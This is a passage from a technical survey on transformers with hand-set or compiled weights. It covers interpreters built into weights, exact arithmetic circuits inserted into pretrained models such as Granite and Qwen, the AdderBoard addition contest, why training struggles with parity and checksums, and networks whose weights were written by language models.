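Turkcan ran 111 tests, from single instructions to compiled C programs of up to 1,000 steps, and all passed. The larger demonstrations include the game Snake and a Sudoku solver. Adding an instruction that writes to an address computed during the run shortened the solver from 1,085 instructions to 284. A step takes about 10 milliseconds on a graphics card, so one update of a simple 3D game, at about 500 steps, takes about five seconds. For interactive use, an ordinary interpreter can run the programs without the transformer. The machine also completed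 a one-instruction test on a programmable chip, at about 0.3 seconds per step.

These runs test the interaction between layers, which the subtraction proof leaves out. They do not prove the whole machine correct, because nothing guarantees that errors stay within the 0.1 that the last layer can repair. Some inputs are also outside the specification. For example, searching for a number that occurs twice in memory returns an average of the two addresses.

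### The Percepta interpreter

The company Percepta built a computer from a transformer that generates one token at a time, as a language model does. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes weights that implement an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level instruction set to which C and many other languages can be compiled. The network has 7 layers and a residual stream of width 36, split among 18 two-dimensional heads.

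The prompt for adding 3 and 5 contains instructions to push 3, push 5, add, and output the result. The network then writes 3, 5 and 8, each followed by the change in the stack's height (+1, +1 and −1). It cannot erase anything, so it reconstructs the machine's current state from these changes. To find the height, which is the sum of the changes, an attention head averages them and a later layer multiplies the average by the number of positions. The feed-forward layers are gated, so they can compute such products exactly.

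For memory, the heads use the quadratic look-up, with the key $(2j, -j^2)$ for index $j$ and the query $(i, 1)$. An ordinary implementation compares the query with every earlier key, so each new token takes longer than the last. Two-dimensional keys allow a faster search. They are points in a plane, and the highest-scoring key is the point furthest in the direction of the query. This point is always a corner of the *convex hull*, the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. Along the relevant side of the hull, the scores rise to a single peak and then fall, so a program can find the peak by repeatedly halving the range it searches.

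In the earlier look-up of address 3, keys 1 to 4 scored 5, 8, 9 and 8. Comparing the scores of keys 2 and 3 rules out a peak to the left of 3, and comparing those of keys 3 and 4 rules out one to the right. With a million keys, about 20 such comparisons replace a million dot products. Software outside the network maintains the hull as tokens arrive. This search computes the same function as hard attention in less time.

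The method depends on hard attention because softmax uses every score. Tzamos suggests approximating softmax by applying it only to the $k$ highest-scoring keys, which nested hulls can supply. The article's PyTorch code uses the standard attention module, which computes softmax, so it matches the fast version only if the score gaps are large enough for the attention weights on lower-scoring keys to round to zero.

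The systems divide the work as follows:

| System | In the weights | In the input | In the outer loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr | one program | data | nothing |
| ALTA | one program | data | repetition of the layer, stopping rule |
| SUBLEQ machine | interpreter for one instruction | program, memory, scratchpad | return of the whole output as the next input |
| Loom | interpreter for 22 instructions | program, memory, scratchpad | the same, until the program counter is 0 |
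| Percepta | WebAssembly interpreter | program and data as tokens | token generation, hull search |

Loom overwrites a fixed-size memory, so every step takes the same amount of computation. Percepta's record grows with each token, and the computation needed for a look-up grows with the logarithm of the record's length.

Percepta's system generated more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor. Each instruction takes at most five tokens, so the system ran at least 6,000 instructions per second, compared with about 100 for Loom on a graphics card. It ran a compiled Sudoku solver that solved every puzzle in the benchmarks Percepta used and finished a famously hard one by Arto Inkala in under three minutes. At 30,000 tokens per second, three minutes is enough for about 5.4 million tokens.

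Tzamos argues that if the compiled solver is correct, so is the transformer's execution of it. This holds only if the arithmetic is precise enough, and the article does not specify a number format. The limit of 4,096 for exact squares in 32-bit floating point applies here too, and in 64-bit it rises to about 95 million. Running sums over millions of tokens also need enough digits to recover a whole number from an average. The long Sudoku runs are evidence that the precision was sufficient there, but they do not show how long a run can be.

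Other programmers have taken up the idea. In *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, @austegard.com set out to validate Percepta's claims. The code page *llm as computer* lists a compiled transformer with 55 instructions, written in both NumPy and PyTorch, and tests of whether the two versions agree. *WASM Interpreter Transformer* describes another hand-compiled interpreter, which uses quadratic keys and gated layers. Percepta has published its compiler, which can put a program directly into the weights, and *MLX Python port of Percepta's transformer-vm* includes a tool for comparing the port's output with the original's on four small programs. A port is a weaker check than a separate construction because it can copy the original's mistakes. The separate constructions support the claim that such weights can execute programs, but the speed and Sudoku figures come from Percepta's own runs.

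## Exact circuits inserted into pretrained language models

The networks in the previous section have architectures that were chosen along with their weights. They omit layer normalisation, use convenient position encodings and give every variable its own coordinates. A pretrained language model already has an architecture, and weights trained for another purpose.

Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, compiled circuits for six-digit arithmetic into two such models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B, without any training. Several features of these models get in the way of the usual constructions:

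- RMSNorm multiplies everything a layer reads by a factor $\lambda$ that depends on the whole vector at that token. It can vary more than 250-fold, and the designer doesn't know it in advance.
- The feed-forward layers are gated and have no biases, so they cannot add a constant.
- Rotary position encoding turns queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions. Attention scores can then depend on the distance between tokens, but no coordinate contains the position itself, as the quadratic look-up requires.
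- The language model uses every direction of the residual stream, so no coordinates are free.
- Qwen's embeddings are tied, which means that one matrix both encodes the input tokens and scores the output tokens. A mark that the circuit adds to a digit's embedding also changes that digit's output score.
- The models normally run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only eight significant binary digits.

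### One gated layer cannot compute a step at every scale

Suppose a circuit stores a number $x$ next to a positive reference value $r_0$. After RMSNorm, the next layer receives $\lambda x$ and $\lambda r_0$, where $\lambda$ is the scale factor applied by the normalization. That layer should output 1 if $x$ exceeds the threshold $\tau r_0$ and 0 otherwise, regardless of $\lambda$.

A gated layer without biases computes

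$$F(u) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\phi(W_{\text{gate}}u) \odot (W_{\text{up}}u)\big), \qquad \phi(s) = \mathrm{SiLU}(s) = \frac{s}{1+e^{-s}} .$$

(SiLU is the function called Swish above.) Its value is never larger in size than its input. If a hidden unit has the gate input $a_i$ and the other input $b_i$ at $\lambda = 1$, then at scale $\lambda$ its output satisfies

$$|\phi(\lambda a_i)\cdot \lambda b_i| \le \lambda^2 |a_i b_i| .$$

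The layer's output is a fixed weighted sum of these units, so it shrinks at least as fast as $\lambda^2$ as $\lambda$ goes to 0. A step would have to stay at 1, so no choice of weights can compute it at every positive scale.

On a bounded range of scales, the argument shows only that the weights must be at least of order $1/\lambda_{\min}^2$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest scale. It doesn't rule out a single layer with very large weights. Sah's two-layer construction also works only on a bounded range.

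### Cancelling the scale with two layers

A gated layer can approximately divide $\lambda x$ by $\lambda r_0$, which removes $\lambda$. Give one hidden unit the gate input $-c\lambda r_0$ and the other input $-c\lambda x$. With $t = c\lambda r_0$, its output is

$$\frac{x}{r_0}\cdot\frac{t^2}{e^t+1} .$$

The second factor is small when $t$ is small, peaks near $t = 2.2$ and vanishes when $t$ is large. A single unit therefore responds only to a limited range of scales. Sah uses many units whose values of $c$ are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, each $e^{0.55} \approx 1.73$ times the last. Changing $\lambda$ then shifts the response from some units to others but hardly changes the total. For $x = r_0 = 1$, and with the outputs multiplied by the constant $12 \cdot 0.55/\pi^2$, the units contribute:

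| $c$ | 0.33 | 0.58 | 1 | 1.73 | 3.00 | 5.21 | 9.03 | 15.6 | 27.1 | others | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 1$ | 0.031 | 0.080 | 0.180 | 0.302 | 0.285 | 0.099 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.017 | 1.000 |
| $\lambda = 0.333$ | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.031 | 0.080 | 0.180 | 0.302 | 0.285 | 0.099 | 0.007 | 0.002 | 1.000 |

With infinitely many units, the relative error of this sum would be below 0.0000063. A finite set adds error at the ends of its range.

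The step needs two layers. The first computes $p = s \cdot \mathrm{SiLU}(s)$ for $s = \beta\lambda(x - \tau r_0)$, where $\beta$ is a large constant. At $s = 16$ this is 256, and at $s = -16$ it is about 0.00003. The size of $p$ still depends on $\lambda$, but the two cases differ by a factor of millions. The second layer divides $p$ by itself with the same set of gates, which gives nearly 1 if $p$ is within the gates' range and nearly 0 if $p$ is far below it. The division also cancels the new unknown factor from the second layer's RMSNorm. When Sah replaced the spaced gates with a single calibrated scale, accuracy on arithmetic fell to 8.3 per cent for Granite and 20 per cent for Qwen.

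### Moving values between tokens

The circuit also has to bring the digits of both numbers together. In Granite, Sah sets the queries and keys so that the score at distance $D$ is proportional to

$$\sum_m w_m \cos\big((D - d_0)\,\omega_m\big),$$

where $d_0$ is the wanted distance and the $\omega_m$ are the model's fixed rotation speeds. If all the $w_m$ are positive, the scores at wrong distances stay above 0.61, compared with 1 at the right one. Allowing negative $w_m$ lowers them to −0.355 or less at every offset from $d_0$ up to 1,024. Tokens that hold nothing for the circuit have zero keys and zero values. They score 0, so they attract the attention when the wanted token is empty, and they contribute nothing to the output. The head copies the reference value together with the number, so the receiving token can divide out the sender's unknown scale. Softmax still leaks a little, and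 later steps have to remove the error.

In Qwen, 24 of the 32 layers use *Gated DeltaNet* instead of attention. Each Gated DeltaNet head keeps a matrix as memory and updates it at every token, and a short convolution gives the head access to the last four tokens. Sah zeroes the gate that preserves the memory and fetches values only through the convolution. The identity $\mathrm{SiLU}(u) - \mathrm{SiLU}(-u) = u$, used earlier for products, passes a number through the activation unchanged. Several layers in a row can fetch values from up to nine tokens back. Sah leaves the eight attention layers unchanged.

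### Why the circuit needs extra width

Making room for a circuit inside the existing residual vectors damages the language model. If the vectors vary in every direction, clearing any $K$ directions removes an average squared length of at least the sum of the $K$ smallest eigenvalues of their covariance matrix. In Granite, clearing enough room for the arithmetic circuit raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 14.3 to 1,743.

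*Tracr-Injection*, a 2025 method by Vergara-Browne and Soto, keeps the pretrained model's original width. According to Sah, it clears a subspace for a compiled program and then uses gradient training to restore the model's language ability, so training sets part of the final weights.

Sah instead widens the layers, adding 1,140 coordinates to Granite's 2,560 and 2,555 to Qwen's 2,560, and keeps their number and types the same. The original and new coordinates interact only through RMSNorm. Adding $K$ nearly empty coordinates to the original $d$ lowers the mean square, which is corrected by multiplying the original gains by $\sqrt{d/(d+K)}$, or 0.83 for Granite and 0.71 for Qwen. Without this correction, Qwen's score on the science questions of ARC-Challenge fell from 92.7 to 38.5 per cent. A small disturbance remains because the circuit's own values also count towards the mean square.

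Because Qwen ties its input and output embeddings, Sah stores each digit mark in two coordinates. The final normalisation multiplies one by 255 and the other by −255, so the two copies cancel in the output scores unless the circuit has made them differ.

### Where the error bounds guarantee exactness

A carry depends on whether a whole number has reached 10, 20, 30 and so on. The circuit places its thresholds at 9.5, 19.5 and 29.5, so an error below 0.5 cannot change the decision. Sah derived these worst-case errors for stored values of up to 81:

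| Arithmetic | Largest possible error | Carries guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0.15 | yes |
| 32-bit, with weights stored in bfloat16 | 0.24 | yes |
| TF32, a reduced-precision mode of Nvidia chips | 0.31 | yes, for values up to 133 |
| bfloat16, with 32-bit sums | 1.43 | only for values up to 28 |

Between 64 and 128, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.5 apart, so rounding a single result can use up half the permitted error. Where the bfloat16 circuit computes larger carries correctly, this has been observed on the tested problems but is not guaranteed. The guarantees for the other formats cover the carries, but not the reading of the problem or the text the language model writes after the answer.

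When the circuit is off, it adds exactly zero, because an extra signal pushes the gate inputs to about −307, where SiLU rounds to zero in both 32-bit arithmetic and bfloat16. This guarantee requires software that follows the standard floating-point rules, and some faster approximations of the exponential break it.

Division needs still more precision. In a simulation with 10,000 random pairs of six-digit numbers, an eight-layer division circuit gave the right answer for every pair in 32-bit arithmetic, but for only 73.9 per cent of pairs in TF32 and 56.1 per cent in bfloat16.

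### Results on arithmetic

Sah tested addition, subtraction and multiplication on 1,200 problems with positive and negative numbers of up to six digits. In multiplication, the two factors could have at most seven digits in total.

| Measure | Granite 4.2 3B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, first whole number in the output | 15.7% | 47.3% |
| Digits written by the circuit, 32-bit | 100% | 100% |
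| Digits written by the circuit, bfloat16 | 99.17% | 100% |
| First whole number in the output, bfloat16 | 97.1% | 99.5% |
| The same, with no decimal part added | 90.75% | 99.5% |

The lower rows measure what a user would see. A program that passes the problem to Python also got every Granite problem right and needs no extra weights, so the circuit is mainly useful where a model is not allowed to call outside programs.

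For comparison, Sah trained both models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices. After 400 steps on 12,800 examples, Granite reached 42.2 per cent and Qwen 61.7 per cent. The unmodified Qwen scored 47 per cent on one test set and 74 per cent on another, so it is unclear whether the training helped it. The training run was short, so these results are weak evidence of what longer training could achieve.

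A circuit for logical formulas allows a more complete test. Sah tried all 576 formulas with three truth values, two operators and optional negations, each in three prompt formats. Both models got all 1,728 prompts right.

### Effects on language, and failures

The added circuits had little effect on ordinary language tasks. On 4,392 questions about mathematics, science, logic and medicine, Granite's accuracy went from 56.5 to 56.9 per cent and Qwen's from 66.1 to 66.4 per cent. All 14 comparisons stayed within margins that Sah set beforehand. The circuits did not switch on for any of 10,400 prompts outside their task, including similar ones such as sums with decimals. But the modified models sometimes produced different text from the originals. When the original and modified versions each continued 80 prompts by 48 tokens, always choosing the most likely token, Granite's texts matched in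 40 cases and Qwen's in 62.

Most of the remaining arithmetic errors came from the interaction between the circuit and the language model. Given "10+ -8=", Qwen's circuit correctly wrote 2 and switched off, but the language model then appended a 0. In a detailed check of 1,200 problems, all seven of Qwen's failures were of this kind. Granite also made carry errors in bfloat16, such as answering −9,082 for −348 × 29, where 32-bit arithmetic gave the correct −10,092.

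Granite's vocabulary has tokens for groups of up to three digits, but an early version of its circuit wrote one digit per token. The model's score on 60 school mathematics problems fell from 68 to 37 per cent, although the circuit had calculated correctly in 18 of the 19 lost problems. An exact result can still cause later errors if it is written in a form the model has rarely encountered. After the circuit wrote 1245 as four tokens, for example, Granite went on to divide "1.2.4.5" by 15. Writing the digits in the usual groups raised the score to 70 per cent.

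Other failures come from the limits of the design. If a problem starts at the very first token, Granite's vector there can be so large that the circuit misses the number, and the circuit solved only 23 of 32 such problems. Rounding the circuit's own weights to eight or four bits breaks the circuit because the smallest gate weights become zero. In Google's Gemma 4 E4B, later layers reuse keys and values from earlier layers, and these overwrote the circuit's keys and values. After Sah moved the attention steps to earlier layers and corrected for further rescaling, the logic circuit got all 64 test formulas right. Arithmetic has not yet been done in Gemma.

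### A processor in front of the model

Agrawal (2026), in *Qwenputer*, uses the memory of Gated DeltaNet, which Sah switches off. If $S$ is the memory matrix, $k$ a key and $v$ a value, the layer updates the memory by

$$S \leftarrow gS + \beta\, k\,(v - gS^\top k)^\top .$$

The gate $g$ determines how much of the old memory survives, and $\beta$ determines how strongly the new value replaces the old one. With $g = \beta = 1$ and a one-hot key, the update replaces one row and leaves the others unchanged. For example, if two rows hold 5 and 8, writing 3 to the second keeps the 5 and changes the 8 to $8 + (3 - 8) = 3$. With $g = 0.9$, the 5 would fade to 4.5. A one-hot query reads a row back exactly, so the matrix works like ordinary computer memory. Its size doesn't grow with the length of the text.

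Agrawal's compiler uses this memory to build a 32-bit processor that runs RISC-V, an instruction set used in real chips. The processor occupies 11 layers added before the original 32 layers of Qwen 3.5 4B, and it generates a few tokens to execute each instruction. It passed the official RISC-V tests and ran 18 million instructions without an error. Qwen writes its request in the format it already uses for tool calls, and the added layers compute and write the reply.

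On large divisions Qwenputer scored 97.5 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for Qwen with a Python tool and 72.5 per cent for Qwen alone. On large multiplications the figures were 97.5, 100 and 55 per cent. According to PyTorchKR's *Qwenputer, Gated DeltaNet 상태를 RAM으로 취급하여 가중치에 RISC-V CPU를 넣은 실험적 모델* (2026), each set has 40 questions, so Qwenputer and the Python tool differ by one question in both cases. The calculation takes place in the weights, but the system needs an outside program for some of the control, including loading the processor's software into memory and hiding its tokens from Qwen's layers.

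### A language model that fits the number format

Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *LM²*, extended this line of work by compiling a small story-writing model into Qwen3.5-0.8B. They avoid rounding error altogether. Bfloat16 stores every whole number from −256 to 256 exactly, while 257 becomes 256. Each hidden unit of the inner model therefore adds up whole numbers and outputs 1 if the sum $z$ reaches a threshold $\theta$, and 0 otherwise:

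$$[z \ge \theta] = \mathrm{ReLU}(z - \theta + 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z - \theta) .$$

This is the ramp used earlier for comparisons, and it is exact for whole numbers. If the largest and smallest possible sums differ by at most 511, either this formula or its mirror image for $z < \theta$ keeps all its values within 256.

Training keeps the inner model within these limits. The first hidden layer adds 24 table entries between −7 and 7, so its sums span at most 336. The next two layers use only the weights −1, 0 and 1, with at most 500 non-zero weights per unit, so their sums span at most 500. During training, the program computes outputs with rounded weights but updates the unrounded versions. The compiler then copies the finished whole-number model into the added layers, which reproduce its function exactly.

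The inner model's inputs are the last 16 characters and the output of eight memory tables. Each table records which character followed the same short context the last time it appeared, so it works like an induction head. The circuit chooses the next character by comparing every pair of scores among 64 characters, which takes 2,016 comparisons. Its output matched that of a separate integer implementation in every test, including runs of 300 characters.

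The limits reduce the quality of the text. The inner model has 5.7 million non-zero weights and scores 1.145 bits per character on unseen children's stories, where lower is better. A conventional model with only 260,000 parameters, stories260K, scores 0.894. The inner model also loses track of the characters in its stories within a few sentences.

*QwenPU*, Agrawal's extension of Qwenputer with a unit for vector arithmetic, runs stories260K as an ordinary program. According to Chawla and Dhiman, this takes about 25,000 tokens of the large model per character, while LM² takes one. QwenPU can run any network that fits into its memory, whereas LM² contains only the one its compiler put there. Token counts don't measure running time, because the layers differ in size. LM² writes 85 to 90 characters per second on one graphics card when it skips Qwen's original layers. An earlier version that ran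 all the layers wrote about seven.

### How much each circuit enlarges the model

All these systems use only types of layer that the original model already had, but none of them fits into the original dimensions:

| System | Layers | Width | Weights in 16-bit format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sah, Granite 4.2 3B | 40, unchanged | 2,560 → 3,700 | 7.3 → 14.5 GB |
| Sah, Qwen 3.5 4B | 32, unchanged | 2,560 → 5,115 | 8.4 → 20.4 GB |
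| Qwenputer, Qwen 3.5 4B | 32 → 43 | enlarged | 8.4 → 18.8 GB |
| LM², Qwen3.5-0.8B | 24 → 64 | 1,024 → 5,632 | about 1.6 → 18.1 GB |
| LM², Qwen 3.5 4B | 32 → 48 | 2,560 → 11,776 | 8.4 → about 56 GB |

The designers have therefore not shown that a circuit of this size fits into a fixed architecture next to a working language model. Their extra layers do have one advantage over Sah's extra width. The circuit runs before the language model has written anything to the residual stream, so the contents of each of the compiler's own tokens are known.

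Nearly all the added weights are zeros, with only 1.33 million non-zero weights in Sah's circuits for Granite and 2.39 million for Qwen. A program that stores the original matrices and the non-zero parts separately reduces the graphics card memory that Granite needs from 13.55 to 7.89 GiB. The original model needs 6.83 GiB. The program also lets the circuit run in 32-bit arithmetic, where the error bounds hold, while the language model stays in bfloat16 or a smaller format.

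## Hand-set and trained weights compared

The inserted circuits work because their designers already knew an algorithm for the task. Addition is a convenient test of whether training would find weights as good, because people have both hand-set and trained the weights of very small transformers that add.

### The AdderBoard contest

Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains AdderBoard (2026), a public contest to build the smallest transformer that can add two 10-digit numbers. It ranks hand-set and trained networks separately. Every entry must contain self-attention and write its answer one token at a time. The code around the network must be generic enough to work for another task with different weights. Entrants may choose the input format, for example by reversing the digits, as long as the format doesn't encode the answer.

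The test consists of 10 edge cases and 10,000 random pairs, and an entry must get 99 per cent of them right to pass. Some networks that cannot really add would pass. A column passes on an incoming carry without producing one of its own only if its two digits add to 9, which happens one time in ten. A network that can follow a carry through two such columns but not three would fail on only about 0.3 per cent of random pairs. The leading entries get every test case right, which is much better evidence, but the test covers only a tiny fraction of the $10^{20}$ possible pairs.

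### An adder that never computes a carry

*Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* describes a hand-set network with two layers and, by its designer's count, 36 parameters. The input is a start symbol, ten digits, a plus sign, ten digits and an equals sign. The network outputs eleven digits, starting with the most significant.

1. The first layer works out the place value of each digit. It uses ALiBi, a position scheme that lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between query and key. With a slope of $\log 10$, every further step divides the exponential of the score by 10. The head reads only the start symbol, the plus sign and the equals sign, so the value it returns falls by a factor of 10 with each digit after one of these markers.
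2. A gated feed-forward layer multiplies each digit by its place value. The sign is negative after the equals sign, so the digits already written are subtracted from the total.
3. The second layer averages these products over all $N$ positions so far. The result is $R/N$, where $R$ is the part of the sum that the network still has to write. Another head supplies $1/N$, so that the next step can put both sides of its comparison on the same scale.
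4. The last feed-forward layer gives each candidate digit $c$ the score $-|R - (c + \tfrac12)P|$, where $P$ is the place value of the next digit. The highest score normally belongs to the largest digit that still fits into $R$.

The same method gives these results for the shorter sum 47 + 85 = 132:

| Remainder $R$ | Place value $P$ | Distances for the best candidates | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|
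| 132 | 100 | 82 for 0, 18 for 1, 118 for 2 | 1 |
| 32 | 10 | 7 for 2, 3 for 3, 13 for 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | ½ for 1, ½ for 2, 1½ for 3 | 2, after rounding up |

The last digit always produces a tie, so the network needs a small correction there. Otherwise no step deals with carries, because one coordinate holds the whole sum as a single number.

This simplicity depends on two unusual features. Ordinary attention weights add up to 1, which would distort the powers of ten. The designer therefore uses a variant of softmax with an extra 1 in the denominator,

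$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{1 + \sum_{j'} e^{s_{j'}}},$$

and lowers the scores by 30. The sum in the denominator is then only about $10^{-13}$, so each weight is almost exactly $e^{s_j}$. The network also needs 64-bit arithmetic. The sum can have eleven digits, and a 32-bit number holds only about seven.

Most other hand-set entries add column by column. If the position code repeats every 11 positions, the two digits of a column have the same code, and a head can attend to both equally and return their average. Designs that write the last digit first can recover the carry from their own output. If a column holds $a$ and $b$ and the network wrote $o$, then $a + b - o$ is 9 or 10 if the column produced a carry and 0 or −1 if it didn't. For example, if the column holds 7 and 5 and the network wrote 2, then $7 + 5 - 2 = 10$, so there was a carry.

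### The smallest adders

In April 2026, the smallest hand-set adder on the board had 10 parameters and the smallest trained one had 62. Both records are now out of date. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a hand-set adder with 5 parameters, which an AI agent designed in eight minutes. It has one attention layer, two heads, a position code with period 11 and a gate for the carry, and it passed all 10,010 tests. The previous best claim, 6 parameters, was disputed. The trained adder in *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) had already reached 57 parameters in March, also with a perfect score.

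The trained network resembles the hand-set ones in some ways. It places the ten digits at equal intervals along an arc of a circle, so three numbers determine all ten embeddings. *67 Parameters. Perfect Addition*, which describes the previous version, explains that this helps because one coordinate rises with the digit. The average of two digit vectors therefore indicates how large their sum is, and the feed-forward layer can test whether the sum has reached 10. Part of this resemblance comes from Zarechnev's design rather than from training. Zarechnev tied the query and key matrices so that they differ only by a rotation, an idea that came from a hand-set adder and saved 11 parameters.

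The training data mattered as much as the architecture. Long carries are rare in random sums, so Zarechnev oversampled them at first and then reduced their share on a fixed schedule. All three random starts with 74 parameters led to a working adder, compared with about one in ten with 75 parameters and a weaker version of the same idea. Three runs is a small sample, but the two networks are nearly identical, so the difference in training is the likely cause. *Curriculum Pretraining Enables 10-Digit Addition for a 296-Parameter GPT with 99% Accuracy* reports a similar result from training first on numbers of varying length, without changing the architecture.

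Training also has trouble with particular values that a designer can simply write down. Liu, in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, estimated that about ten parameters would be enough for a network that combines neighbouring columns with weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 1. The trained version needed 181, because weights of such different sizes are hard to learn and some ReLU units get stuck at zero. (Liu's networks use short convolutions instead of attention, so they aren't transformers.)

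### Why the parameter counts are hard to compare

The ratio between the parameter counts of trained and hand-set adders mostly reflects how hard people have searched for small adders of each kind, so it is a poor measure of the overhead of training. In March, when the known hand-set adders had 36 to 40 parameters, Zarechnev compared them with a trained adder that had 57 and put the overhead at a factor of 1.43. The five-parameter hand-set adder raises that factor to more than 11, though the trained network hasn't changed.

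Parameter counts also depend on the counting rules. AdderBoard counts a shared weight once and leaves out fixed position codes. Zarechnev's network uses one 2 × 5 matrix for three purposes, so the matrix counts as 10 parameters instead of 30, and the numbers that define the position code aren't counted. The 36-parameter adder's designer gives several totals for much the same network: 95 if every non-zero entry counts, 36 without identity matrices, 28 if one part of the embedding is reused, and perhaps 12 if embeddings aren't counted and the position scheme changes.

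The same logic, carried further, makes the count meaningless. In Ganesan's next session, the agent got the count down to one parameter by writing four of the weights into the program as constants. Ganesan went back to a stricter rule, under which the record is still 5. Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* sets out the rules of a rival contest that also counts frozen weights and most stored tables. A position code that AdderBoard leaves out of the count can therefore add to the count there.

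Parameters also differ in how much information they hold. A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant binary digits and a 32-bit one has 24, but each counts as one parameter. A fairer measure would be the number of bits needed to describe the weights and everything unusual about the architecture. Even then, the two records would come from different architectures. To measure the disadvantage of training, someone would have to train the hand-set architecture itself, which the contest doesn't require.

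### Functions that training finds hard

Parity is the standard example of a function with exact weights that training struggles to find. Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin proposed an explanation in 2024, in *Why Are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* They count, for each string $x$, the bits whose reversal would change the answer, and average over all strings of length $n$:

$$\mathrm{as}(f) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{x} \big|\{\, i : f(x) \ne f(x \text{ with bit } i \text{ reversed}) \,\}\big| .$$

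For strings of 101 bits, this average sensitivity is 1 for "the first bit is 1", about 8 for majority and 101 for parity. Hahn had earlier shown that a single symbol's influence is limited, so a network that responds strongly to every symbol of a long string needs large weights or strong amplification by layer normalisation. Hahn and Rofin proved that such solutions are fragile, because on long inputs a small random change to the weights raises the loss considerably. Such solutions occupy a small part of the space of possible weights, and training is unlikely to settle there. In their experiments, the loss around trained parity networks became steeper as the strings got longer. If the model writes down the running parity after each bit, every step depends on only two bits, which removes the difficulty.

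This account fits the 2026 parity results mentioned in the first section, but sensitivity can't be the only obstacle. "The first bit is 1" is the least sensitive of the three functions, yet Chiang and Cholak's ordinary transformers failed to generalize it to long strings.

Checksums pose a different obstacle to training. The Luhn test for card numbers doubles every second digit, replaces any two-digit result with the sum of its digits, and accepts the number if all the digits then add up to a multiple of 10. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Spec2Weights*, point out that any 15 digits of a random 16-digit number reveal nothing about whether it is valid, because exactly one of the ten values of the missing digit makes it valid. Training therefore cannot begin with a partial pattern and improve on it.

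They also considered the whole family of schemes that double some other selection of digits. If two schemes differ in $k$ positions and agree in at least one, the covariance between their answers is

$$0.05 \cdot 0.2^{k},$$

which is about $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$ for $k = 8$. The variance of a single scheme's answers is 0.09. The gradient is therefore almost the same whichever scheme produced the labels, and contains almost no information about which one to learn. When the team trained a two-layer feed-forward network on 10.2 million numbers, its accuracy stayed between 49.3 and 51.0 per cent on a balanced test. That is consistent with the theorem but doesn't follow from it, because the theorem concerns the choice among many schemes and the experiment used only one.

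### Predicting which solutions carry over to longer inputs

A network can fit its training data and still fail on longer inputs. In 2023, Hattie Zhou and colleagues conjectured that a transformer tends to succeed on longer inputs if a short program in RASP-L solves the task at every length. RASP-L is a version of RASP without the operations that seem hard for transformers to learn, such as arbitrary arithmetic on positions. In their experiments, trained transformers succeeded on longer inputs for counting, sorting and copying strings without repeated symbols, but not for parity, ordinary addition or copying strings with repeated symbols.

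Copying illustrates the reason. If no symbol repeats, an induction head can find the current symbol in the original and output the next one. With repeated symbols, it finds several matches and has no way to select the right one. Zhou and colleagues also turned failures into successes by changing the format. Addition generalized much better to longer numbers once they reversed the digits of the answer and added markers that show which digits belong together, because these changes make a short program possible. AdderBoard fixes the number of digits, so it doesn't test this generalization.

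The conjecture is hard to refute because nobody can be sure that a task has no short program. Xinting Huang and colleagues made it more precise in 2024 by using an extension of C-RASP, the counting language introduced earlier. They proved that an idealised learner succeeds on longer inputs whenever the task has a program in this language. The learner chooses the simplest transformer, by a particular measure, that fits the short inputs. Gradient descent does not necessarily do this, so they also trained real transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. The tasks on which the transformers still succeeded at the longer lengths were largely those with a C-RASP program. For other tasks, such as copying with repetitions, they could prove that no such program exists.

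Later work on C-RASP depth extended this to the number of layers a trained network needs. But the length of a program may not reliably predict which solution training will find. In the ALTA experiments on parity, training tended to produce solutions with fewer layers rather than ones with fewer rules.

### Weights written by language models

Until recently, a person or a compiler chose hand-set weights. In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could write the weights of small networks in a single reply, without running any code. One of these networks, with 20,486 weights, scored 517 points in a simplified version of the video game Breakout, compared with 25 for a network of the same architecture after 500 million steps of reinforcement learning.

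Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* and got scores of 514, 550 and 307. They also asked Astra for networks to play mirrored and upside-down versions of Breakout, which exist nowhere else. These networks did equally well, so Astra wasn't reproducing weights it had seen. The comparison with training is probably unfair, because other researchers reached about 679 on Breakout with a well-tuned version of the same learning method, although their set-up may differ.

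The written network is a program expressed as weights, only 815 of which are non-zero. Two language models independently translated it into Python, and both versions chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. Every language model in the study scored higher when it wrote its strategy in Python than when it wrote it as weights.

Hand-set weights give much weaker results when there is no program to translate into weights. Astra's hand-set networks for recognising handwritten digits classified 49.6 per cent of images correctly. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82.0 per cent, and training a network with the same architecture as Astra's gives 96.7 per cent.

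None of these networks is a transformer. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) did have language models write transformers, for 13 algorithmic tasks including five-digit addition and multiplication, sorting, and parity of up to 10 bits. Claude Opus 5.5 revised each network over 30 to 50 rounds and saw its score after each round. In all 26 runs, the final network scored 100 per cent on 2,000 hidden examples.

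These transformers also follow known algorithms. For the greatest common divisor, a block of three ReLU units replaces the pair $(A, B)$ with $(|A - B|, \min(A, B))$, and the network repeats this block 1,000 times. The pair (84, 36) becomes (48, 36), (12, 36), (24, 12), (12, 12) and then (0, 12), so the greatest common divisor is 12. On language tasks, where no such algorithm is known, the written transformers did clearly better than always giving the most common answer on three of four tasks, but not on the fourth, detecting paraphrases.

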